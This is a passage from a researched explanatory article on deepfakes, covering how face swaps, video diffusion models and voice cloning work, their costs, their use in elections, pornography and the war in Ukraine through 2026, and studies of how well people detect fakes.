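The discriminator's training pushes this score up and the generator's pushes it down. If the discriminator gives real pictures a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the score is −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance and gives both 0.5, the score falls to −1.39. Missing wrinkles make generated skin easy to detect, so training pushes the generator to draw wrinkles. The maker discards the discriminator after training. In DeepFaceLab, adversarial training made detail visibly more realistic but also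 made training unstable, so the developers had to add another technique to steady it.

### Pictures, computing time and flaws

The common open-source programs needed 2,000 to 5,000 face pictures. Video at 25 frames a second yields 5,000 frames in three minutes and 20 seconds, although a few minutes of someone staring straight ahead would be poor training material. The faker also had to start again for every new pair of people, according to *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026).

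Training could take several days on high-end graphics cards, according to *OGAN* (2020). Petrov and colleagues trained a lightweight version in about three hours on one card, but its faces were only 96 pixels square, too coarse for a close-up. In mid-January 2018 Reddit users released FakeApp, which let people run the method without writing code. The better programs remained difficult to use. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, the free code needed enough data, tweaking and time to deter most amateurs.

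People who could not make a deepfake could buy one. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) found videos for sale for as little as $2.99. One site required 250 photographs of the subject and two days of processing. Individual sellers charged $30 for a custom face swap and $10 for every 50 words in a cloned voice.

The results usually had visible faults. Most programs processed each frame separately, so faces flickered and jittered. A hand or a pair of glasses in front of the face could also cause errors. Faces in early deepfakes did not blink realistically, probably because few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. Researchers built a detector based on this flaw in early 2018. In October 2019 Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfake videos were not good enough to fool most people.

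### Mostly pornography

Reddit closed the deepfakes forum on 7 February 2018, three months after it opened, but by then the code was public. Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Pornography made up 96 percent of them, and every subject in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman. Nearly all of those women were actresses or musicians, a quarter of them South Korean. The four largest sites together had more than 134 million views. The researchers mostly skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet, so the true total was higher.

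The other 4 percent comes to about 620 videos. Politicians made up 12 percent of the people shown on the 14 YouTube channels that Ajder and colleagues examined. If that share held for all 620 videos, about 75 showed politicians, and many of those were presumably jokes.

The faults in face swaps mattered less in pornography. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that believing a face swap required suspension of disbelief, which viewers of pornography readily supply. The videos still harmed the women in them, since a video can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake. Private individuals were also targets. David Doermann of the University at Buffalo told NPR that people had used early fakes for revenge on a spouse or partner.

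### The forecasts

In April 2018 BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele released a video, meant as a warning, in which Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump until a split screen revealed Peele doing the voice. It had more than 4.8 million views by September, according to Bloomberg's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). The clip was poor evidence that anyone could now make such a video. Bustle reports that a BuzzFeed producer combined FakeApp with professional effects software, started from real footage of an Obama speech, and needed 56 hours of rendering. Peele was also good at impersonating Obama.

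Politicians were alarmed. Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States had once taken ten aircraft carriers and now took only a realistic fake video. In one survey, 42 percent of people thought it very or extremely likely that someone would use deepfakes to mislead voters in 2020. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collected many such warnings, along with a rare prediction from the security company Nisos that little would happen. The table adds a wager that Political Wire (2018) quoted from *Wired*, and a prediction by the technology researcher Tim Hwang in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (2018).

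| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Crootof, law researcher, June 2018 | Before the end of 2018, a deepfake will disrupt an election campaign somewhere and pass 2 million views before anyone debunks it | No such case is among those Meneses collected |
| Tim Hwang, December 2018 | Deepfakes will make no significant appearance in the 2020 US elections | Right |
| Adam Schiff, congressman, 2019 | Viral deepfakes could pollute the 2020 elections unless platforms act first | Platforms wrote rules, and few deepfakes appeared |
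| Nisos, 2019 | No widespread use in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including 2020 | Right |
| Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, law professors, 2019 | Well-made and well-timed fakes are bound to tip an election sooner or later | Gave no date, so 2020 could not refute it |

The most serious political incident of these years involved a video that was probably genuine. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of sight for months when the government released a New Year's address in which he looked odd. Opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, and the government said Bongo had had a stroke. Chesney and Citron had warned of a related danger, the liar's dividend, in which a guilty person dismisses a real recording as fake.

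### Pelosi and the 2020 election

The political fake that did spread widely was a slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which took no machine learning to make. In May 2019 somebody slowed the clip to about 75 percent of its original speed, which made her seem to slur her words. (The Associated Press (2019) wrote that it was slowed *by* 75 percent, which would have made a ten-second sentence last 40 seconds instead of about 13.) Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press, "Anybody can do this." Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani shared the clip, and one copy on Facebook passed 2.4 million views, according to VICE News' *Trump Supporters Are Hyping a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi Appearing Drunk*.

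The 2020 campaign followed the same pattern. On 30 August Steve Scalise, a senior Republican congressman, shared a video edited to distort Joe Biden's views on police funding. The same day Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, posted another that made Biden seem to fall asleep during a television interview. The Washington Post's *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here’s how we can prepare* describes both videos but acknowledges that deepfakes were not yet playing a major role. Another viral clip misled viewers only through its caption, which falsely claimed that Biden was wearing a wire at a debate. The supposed wire was a crease in his shirt, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021).

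Machine learning played a minor part in the campaign. Trump tweeted a faked clip of Biden sticking out his tongue. One expert quoted in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* said she would class it as a deepfake. A dossier on Biden's son Hunter was attributed to "Martin Aspen", who did not exist and whose portrait was a generated photograph. The campaign group RepresentUs openly used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un in advertisements about the fragility of democracy.

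### Why a simple edit was enough

Meneses argues that the forecasts failed partly because people heeded them. Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against deceptive synthetic videos in early 2020. California banned deceptive videos of candidates within 60 days of an election. Voters and journalists had also grown warier. Some fakers may well have given up, and platforms may have blocked deepfakes that the public never heard about. But Hwang had already noted that deepfakes were absent from the 2018 midterm elections, which predated all of these rules. Twitter's rule also covered ordinary manipulated video, yet plenty of it still circulated.

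Good detection software does not explain it either. The winning program in a Facebook competition to spot deepfakes missed more than a third of those in the test.

The better explanation is that deepfakes took more effort and risk and offered little extra. Farid compared a deepfake to a bazooka and a spliced video to a slingshot, and told NPR that "the slingshot works". In a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang lists the drawbacks of deepfakes as the time to train a model, the need for suitable footage, and the risk that someone would trace the fake to its maker. Slowing a clip avoids most of these. Thousands of pornographic face swaps show that people could find the time and footage when they wanted to. But a political deepfake also had to convince viewers, and in 2020 a slowed recording of the real Pelosi was more convincing than most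 face swaps. The evidence here is mainly about reach, since view counts do not measure how many people believed she was drunk.

Simple edits, however, require footage that already comes close to the false claim. Slowing down footage of Pelosi speaking could make her seem drunk, but there was no footage of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, saying anything like "surrender".

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his troops to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of the newspaper *Segodnya*, according to The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president*. They also broke into the television channel Ukraine 24, where a summary ran in the scrolling text, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).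 The hackers used the credibility of the two news outlets because viewers would have had little reason to trust the video if it had come from an anonymous account.

In the fake video, Zelensky's head was "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body" (Fortune, 2022). Ukraine's government had warned about this kind of video on 2 March, Zelensky quickly replied, and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed it from its platforms. It is hard to say whether the poor quality, the warning, the reply or the removal mattered most, because a better video would have met the same warning and reply. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune not to assume that such fakes "will always be so badly executed".

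## Generated video and cloned voices, 2023 to 2026

The Zelensky fake looked crude partly because its makers had to fit a head to a body. Video generators, which became widely available between 2023 and 2025, create the head, body, room and lighting together from a typed description. The faker no longer needs a lookalike, existing footage or a collection of face pictures.

### Making a scene out of noise

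Most video generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers collect videos with written descriptions and add random noise to them, like the static on an untuned television. For each value in a clip, such as the brightness of one pixel:

noisy value = a × original value + b × noise

The developers vary a and b, keeping a² + b² equal to 1. When a is close to 1 the clip is nearly clean, and when it is close to 0 the clip is nearly all noise. The network receives the noisy clip, the description and the amount of noise, and estimates the noise that was added. Because the developers added the noise themselves, they can measure the error in the estimate and adjust the network to reduce it.

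Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.5, a is 0.6, b is 0.8 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the software can recover the original, since (−0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 0.6 is 0.5. If the estimate is −0.9 instead, the recovered value is 0.37.

To make a new clip, the software starts from pure static, with no original video hidden in it. The network still estimates which part is noise, the software removes a little of it, and this repeats, often a few dozen times. The early steps set large shapes, such as where a person stands, and later ones add detail such as skin texture. A single step would not work because, given pure static, the network's best estimate is roughly the average of every video that fits the description. That average is blurry, as it was for the wrinkles in early face swaps. After a small step, fewer videos match the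 half-formed clip, so the next estimate is sharper. Many recent models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from static to finished clip, but they also work in steps.

The description (the prompt) steers every step. In a common method the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

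If the two estimates are 0.25 and 0.20 and w is 5, the software uses 0.45. A larger w makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but too large a value makes the colours garish and the results more alike.

A video generator removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together, whereas most early face-swap programs handled each frame separately. An encoder first compresses the clip, in one common design by a factor of eight in height and width and four in time. Five seconds of video at 16 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels then becomes 20 slices, which the network divides into 72,000 small patches. When the network estimates the noise in one patch, it can draw on all the others, so a man's tie can look the same in the fourth second as in the first. Comparing every patch with every other takes about 5 billion operations, and the network does this many times in each denoising step.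 Doubling the length of the clip quadruples that number, which is one reason generated clips have usually been short.

The faker can also supply a real photograph, such as a news picture of a minister at a lectern. The software keeps it as the opening frame and generates later frames consistent with it.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used both methods to build a test for detection software. They took 271 real five-second clips, each showing one person speaking, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 model describe each clip from four of its frames. Seven generators made clips from the descriptions alone, and the three open-source ones also made clips from the first frame of the real video. Clips made from a description show someone who resembles the speaker in a similar room, while clips made from the first frame show the speaker's actual face. Viewers who watched the clips without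 sound caught only about half of the fakes.

### Copying a voice

A short recording contains much of what makes a voice recognisable, including its pitch, its accent and the resonance of the speaker's throat and mouth. One way to clone a voice uses three neural networks. The first, an encoder trained on thousands of speakers, summarises the voice as a list of numbers, much as a face-swap encoder summarises a face. The second uses those numbers and a script to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The third, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

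In January 2023 Microsoft researchers announced a different method, VALL-E, that needed a three-second sample. It converts sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed list and learns to predict the next code, as a language model predicts the next word. Given the codes for three seconds of speech and the text of a new sentence, it speaks the sentence in the same voice and reproduces the acoustics of the room. The short sample is enough because the network has already trained on about 60,000 hours of other people's speech. A longer sample usually gives a better copy, though, because three seconds of calm talk doesn't capture how a person sounds when laughing or shouting.

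Until 2025 most video generators made silent clips. A faker who wanted speech had to clone a voice and then run separate lip-sync software. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated picture and sound together, and OpenAI's Sora 2 did the same later that year. In a typical joint system, the software removes noise from compressed picture and sound tracks over the same steps. The network can use each track when it estimates the noise in the other, so a speaker's lips close when the sound track has a "p".

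### Time and money

The open-source models in DF26 differed greatly in speed. On one Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, a five-second clip took about 3 minutes with LTX 2.3, 12 with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 33 with Wan 2.2. The LTX model was a "distilled" version, trained to finish in fewer steps. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the three clips would cost about 15 cents, 60 cents and $1.65. Few people own such a processor, but commercial services run the models for their customers. Alibaba charges $6 for a 30-second clip from Wan3.0, according to gen-ai.news, a site that covers these tools. Some attempts fail, so a usable clip may cost several times as much.

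The price of a convincing talking-head video had already dropped by 2023. Before Bangladesh's January 2024 election, a pro-government site posted a video in which an AI-generated "World News" anchor accused American diplomats of interfering. Ingram, in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, cites the Financial Times's finding that the video was made with HeyGen, a service that cost as little as $24 a month.

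To doctor a photograph, someone has to find suitable pictures, cut them out cleanly and match the light, shadows and grain. A video generator can produce a scene from a one-sentence description, including the shadows, because its network has learned from real footage how they usually fall.

Commercial services restrict what users can generate, so Shykula and colleagues left official statements out of their commercial tests. In the other two categories, casual clips and studio interviews, the services refused only six of about 800 requests. But the prompts described people's appearance without naming anyone, so this is a poor test of whether a service would refuse to imitate a president. Someone who runs an open-source model on a rented processor can ignore these rules.

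### No original to find

A fact-checker can expose a doctored photograph by finding the original, as the Library of Congress did with its false portrait of General Grant. The same approach works on cheapfakes. During India's 2024 election, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict his opponent's victory. Anyone with the full recording could show what he had said.

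A clip generated from a prompt has no original video, although the model may have been trained on thousands of hours of footage. A search for matching images will at best find other copies of the fake. The exception is a clip that begins with a real still, since a search may find the original photograph.

The checker has to rely on other evidence, such as watermarks. GADMO, a German-Austrian network of fact-checkers, found Sora 2's watermark visible in several fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers, but anyone can crop or blur a watermark. Physical mistakes also help. In July 2026 a Russian military blogger posted footage of a soldier raising a flag in a village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, both Russian and Ukrainian sources identified it as AI-altered because the soldier had improbable proportions and suddenly vanished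 from the scene. Otherwise the checker must look for other footage of the event, which takes time and is of little help when only a few people could have been there.

### Sound without a picture

A fake voice recording offers even less to check, because it has no hands, shadows or lips. A bad connection or a hidden microphone would explain any oddities, and an ordinary telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, removing much of the detail that might reveal a synthetic voice. If the recording supposedly captures a private conversation, nobody else can have filmed it from another angle.

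The spread of audio is also hard to track. A robocall (an automated call that plays a recording) leaves no public post for a fact-checker to find or a Community Notes writer to correct. People forward voice messages between private groups, and researchers cannot count the listeners.

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is the most often cited case. Two days before the vote, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of synthetic speech. But Slovakia has a campaign silence in the 48 hours before polls open, which made a public rebuttal difficult. At the time, Facebook's rule against manipulated media covered video but not audio.

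Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18 percent to 23, and many commentators cited the recording as a cause. The evidence for this is thin. Smer had led most polls before the recording appeared, and nobody knows how many voters heard it, believed it or changed their minds. Still, it was shrewdly timed, leaving Šimečka hardly any chance to answer.

The Biden robocall is better documented. On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, a cloned voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. A New Orleans street magician made the audio and said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. In 2019 a seller would have charged $10 for every 50 words. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant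 who had hired the magician, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

The robocall was one of the cases that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took every item in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide, judged whether its maker meant to deceive, and estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

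Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. A California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists had AI presenters read the news so that the government could not punish the people who wrote it. Of the 22 campaign uses, 19 were apparently meant to improve campaign materials. The 39 also include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, so not all of them were harmless.

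Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that an impersonator, a video editor or a Photoshop expert could have made each of the other 39 for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Two of the pictures Donald Trump shared to suggest that Taylor Swift's fans supported him were real photographs of a fan who did. In one count of misinformation about the American election, cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes seven to one. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation spreads mostly among people who already agree with it and want more, so extra fakes compete for the same attention and more convincing ones add little.

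Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are sensible for a single item, but a few hundred dollars is several hundred times what the magician said he spent, which matters to someone who wants a thousand items. Hiring people also creates witnesses. The estimates hold only if a suitable performer exists. Many people can imitate Joe Biden's voice, but an impersonator of a Slovak opposition leader would be harder to find, and a few hundred dollars would not have bought a realistic film of a city under bombardment. The database also contains only cases that journalists heard about. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have gaps, though another list they checked, which started earlier, had only 133 entries.

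*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content with AI, including influencers and consultants, offers a different explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were scarce. These creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because passing off a fake as real could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If this is right, better and cheaper generators alone would not lead people who sign their work to make many more deceptive fakes, though anonymous accounts and foreign militaries have much less to lose by making them.

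### War and disaster footage

*Wired*'s cases, like earlier fakes, mostly concerned well-known people. By 2026 fakers could also fake events convincingly. In early March, days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, an AI-generated video showed missiles raining down on Tel Aviv and buildings collapsing. Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared it. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, report that hundreds of accounts shared the clip and tens of thousands of people watched it. It was one of hundreds of AI-generated videos about the conflict on X.

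Fakers had previously illustrated wars with old footage or scenes from video games, which cost nothing. That material still had to resemble the place in question, and a search could often find its source. The Tel Aviv video showed the city and the event that viewers expected to see. Araud was fooled even though he had served as ambassador there.

Disasters create the same demand for pictures. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AI-generated clips spread alongside recycled footage of disasters in Venezuela and China. The motive was attention rather than politics. Recycled footage was still worth posting, but a generator can produce new flood footage whenever the old clips become too familiar.

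The war in Ukraine has produced the longest run of cases, many showing soldiers who do not exist. The German broadcaster DW traced one clip to a TikTok channel with dozens of similar ones, all supposedly showing Ukrainian soldiers crying in military vehicles. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that in May 2026 a Facebook page called "Soldier's Truth" posted an invented soldier who had not been home for two years and wondered whether his sacrifice was necessary. Polish experts connected other clips, showing "Polish soldiers", to the Kremlin and noticed mistranslated scripts and altered uniforms in them (Kyiv Post, *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views*, 2026).

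In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels returned to the method of the Zelensky fake, circulating deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. This account comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, by way of gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

| Fake | Reported views | Reported by |
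|---|---|---|
| Crying Ukrainian soldiers, dozens of clips | Most a few thousand each, at least four over 800,000 | DW |
| Soldier who had not been home for two years | Over 915,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| "Polish soldiers" | 300,000 | Kyiv Post |
| Two Ukrainian lawmakers | About 130,000 in two weeks | gen-ai.news |

The crying soldier clips varied widely in reach. Somebody made dozens of them and almost nobody saw most of them, so cheap production mainly gave the maker more chances at a hit. The fakes in the table are there because they were successful, so they are a bad guide to how far the average fake spreads. View counts can also exceed the number of people who watched, because platforms count repeat viewings and videos that play automatically as somebody scrolls.

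The fake videos of invented soldiers spread at least as widely as those of lawmakers. This could be chance, or the result of comparing Telegram with TikTok and Facebook. But inventing a person also helps a faker, because a real person can record a denial, as Zelensky did. One crying soldier did have a real person's face, that of Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber. He posted a video saying that the soldier was clearly not him and that many people believed it was.

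Armies now use AI-altered video to claim territory. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least eight suspected AI-altered videos of soldiers raising flags posted by Russian sources in June 2026, at least 13 in July and at least 14 in August. The Financial Times reported in November that Russian units were faking the capture of Ukrainian towns, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The cameramen of 1898 staged battles for audiences at home because they could not film real ones. Flag videos may also have to satisfy the soldiers' own commanders, and they are hard to check because the front line is too dangerous for journalists.

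### Advertisements with a sponsor's name on them

In the American midterm elections of 2026, fakery came from candidates and registered political groups. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI, with about $20 million spent on showing them. By early September, the totals had risen to 164 advertisements and nearly $80 million. By 11 October, they were 220 and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The project had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. The final spending figure for 2026 was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

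These figures cover the cost of showing the advertisements, not of making them. The October totals average about $620,000 per advertisement, roughly 100,000 times the $6 that Alibaba charges for a 30-second clip, the length of a standard television spot. Even allowing for staff, scripts and failed attempts, nearly all the money went to reaching an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before 2024 that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and the campaigns' budgets fit that argument well.

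The category is much wider than deception and includes a generated handshake that replaces stock footage as well as invented speeches by opponents. It is also incomplete. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and flagged visuals that appeared synthetic. They would miss an advertisement whose AI footage nobody noticed. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and more than 70 percent of the videos they had found by October carried none. More attentive searching may account for some of the growth since 2024, but it could hardly explain a rise of more than 3,000 times.

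Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81 percent of the advertisements and 88 percent of the spending in October. Deck later put the Republican share of the advertisements at 90 percent, which is closer to the October share of the spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technique, and that Republican voters were more likely to accept this one because their leaders had praised AI. That fits the argument in *Generative Propaganda* about reputations, since a fake with the sponsor's name on it does little harm to the sponsor's reputation if the party's supporters do not mind it.

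In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement by the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico accused the makers of lying. AI advertisements from the group Citizens for Sanity had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June, according to PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer people than that saw them. Publishing a political deepfake is a crime in Texas only in the 30 days before an election, and these advertisements ran more than four months before it.

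## Whether people have become worse at telling real from fake

Viewers in 2026 misjudge many videos, but that alone does not show that people have become worse at judging them. Viewers may have lost some skill, or the fakes may have improved while skill stayed the same. The difference matters because training might restore a lost skill but cannot help people see faults that are no longer there.

Researchers can separate a decline in people's skill from an improvement in the fakes by holding one of them fixed. To test for a loss of skill, they could show the same fakes to similar people several years apart. To test whether the fakes have improved, they can show old and new ones to the same people in one sitting. Most studies do neither, because each tests one set of fakes on one group of people.

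### Why accuracy figures do not line up

Comparing published accuracy figures by date can't reliably show whether people have become worse at telling real from fake. The studies use different measures, as Somoray and colleagues pointed out, and accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose.

Even judgments of genuine recordings depend on the fakes heard alongside them. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners heard 40 recordings of real people mixed with 40 voices that an AI tool had invented, and called 81 percent of the real recordings human. A second group of 50 heard the same recordings mixed with voice clones, which were more convincing, and called only 62 percent of the real recordings human. The two experiments took place on the same day, so a change in the public's skill could not explain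 the gap.

How often people catch a fake also depends on its type. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers caught 79 percent of the clips animated from a still picture but only 43 percent of those made from a written description. Shykula and colleagues, whose DF26 test the previous section introduced, found the opposite pattern for the three open-source generators that could make clips either way. Viewers caught 35 percent of the clips that began with a real frame and 47 percent of those made from text. Both teams animated stills with a version of the LTX model, but *Synthetic Realities* used an earlier version and showed film scenes, historical footage and landscapes, while every DF26 clip shows one person talking.

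Viewers also do better when they know they are looking for fakes. In an experiment published by Matthew Groh and colleagues in 2022, people looking for deepfakes judged 66 percent of the videos correctly. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) compares this with 51 percent in its own survey, where participants had not been told to look for fakes. The two groups saw different videos, so the warning may not account for all of the 15-point difference.

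### Tests on older fakes

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their search ended in October 2024, so nearly all the fakes predate the generators of 2025 and 2026. The intervals in the table give the plausible range for the true average.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
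| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 56% | 49–62% | 67 |

Diel and colleagues describe this as performance at chance level because every interval includes 50 percent. That leaves guessing possible but doesn't show that people guessed. The audio interval runs from worse than chance to right five times in six, and that width reflects disagreement among the eight results more than how well people detect fake audio. Diel and colleagues also calculated a 39 percent chance of catching a deepfake, which suggests that people mostly erred by accepting fakes as real.

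In a much larger single study, *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), students could not tell generated faces from real ones but did better than chance on video. The 2,203 students in the first test rated 200 faces each, half of them generated, and called 31 percent of the fake faces and 33 percent of the real ones fake. Another 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them deepfakes. They caught 50 percent of the fakes and accepted 75 percent of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 0.67. They were right about 63 percent of the videos, which the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* rounds up to two-thirds.

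According to the university's announcement, people still have an advantage over software at spotting fake videos. That holds for the fakes in the study, but the study used old material even though it came out in January 2026. The faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator from about 2020, and the videos came from a collection that researchers described in 2020. None of the videos had fully generated scenes, which anyone could make by the time the study appeared.

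The old material allows a rough check on skill because Groh's 2022 experiment drew its videos from the same collection. People were right 66 percent of the time in Groh's experiment and 63 percent in Pehlivanoglu's. The two teams selected different clips, and only Pehlivanoglu's tested a group of Florida students, so a three-point gap means little. But the gap would probably be larger if people had become much worse at spotting deepfakes of this type.

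### Old and new fakes in one sitting

DF26, published in September 2026, comes closer to a fair test of whether the fakes have improved. Shykula and colleagues mixed their new clips with two existing collections of deepfakes. CelebDF++ contains face swaps and software-animated faces, and DeepSpeak v2 contains face swaps, lip-syncs and talking avatars. In each session, a participant judged 30 silent five-second clips in random order, five real and five fake from each of the three collections. Participants could replay a clip up to ten times, and nobody told them how many were fake.

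The researchers collected 232 sessions but did not record who took part. From the timing of the sessions, they estimate that there were 118 participants, most of them students at technical universities, which means many took the test more than once.

| Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
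| DF26, generators of 2025–26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| DF26, only LTX 2.3 clips that begin with a real frame | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.04 |

The d′ values here follow from the pooled percentages. Pooling people of different ability usually makes d′ a little lower than the typical person's, but it should affect all the rows in much the same way. (The counts that Shykula and colleagues give for each generator add up to 51.1 percent of fakes caught, not 52.6, which would lower d′ to 0.73.)

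The new fakes were harder to spot. The same people judged all three collections in one sitting, so a general loss of skill cannot explain the differences between the rows. A change in suspicion cannot explain them either, since viewers wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real clips in every collection.

The improvement is smaller than the averages suggest, however. CelebDF++ combines the output of 22 methods, some of which were easy to spot. Viewers caught 83 percent of the clips in which software had animated a face or redrawn its mouth, but only 59 percent of the face swaps. The d′ for face swaps was about 0.9, not far above that for the new generators. Viewers caught only 48 percent of the swaps from the original Celeb-DF collection, which dates from 2019, although that figure rests on 84 answers. A good face swap could therefore already fool about half of viewers who were looking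 for it. The newer generators fool viewers about as often, but they create the whole scene.

How often viewers caught the fakes also varied greatly among the new generators. They caught 77 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75 percent from Wan 2.6, about the same as for the older collections, but only 48 percent from Google's Veo 3.1. On a public leaderboard for video quality, Grok Imagine scored highest of the seven and HunyuanVideo 1.5 lowest, yet viewers caught only 43 percent of HunyuanVideo's clips made from text. Perhaps raters reward a polished look, which makes a clip of somebody talking to a webcam seem suspicious.

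Each LTX 2.3 clip in one group started from the opening frame of a real video, so it showed the same person, room and lighting. Viewers called 25.2 percent of these clips fake, compared with 24.0 percent of the real ones. The 25.2 percent is based on only 107 answers, so the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. Even at the top of that range, viewers would have had very little ability to tell the clips from real footage.

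Tests on still pictures also suggest that fakes have become harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people detected far fewer of the images made by more advanced models. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, cites an experiment in which people were better at telling real faces from those made by older generators than from those made by StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

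A good result for LTX on one kind of scene does not carry over to all scenes. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to continue it from the first frame. Twenty reviewers labeled 60.3 percent of the fakes as generated, along with 22.8 percent of the real clips, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. They identified 65 percent of the clips from an LTX model. A flood or a running crowd has many moving parts that a model can get wrong, whereas a person talking for five seconds barely moves. The reviewers also had far more practice than Shykula's students; each judged nearly 2,700 clips on average, about nine in ten of them fake.

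Even so, they caught only 41 percent of the clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 45 percent of those from Kling. On average, they caught 53 percent of the clips from five commercial generators and 69 percent of those from the four open-source ones. In DF26, the commercial clips were easier to catch, but all of them came from written descriptions, while many of the open-source clips started from a real frame.

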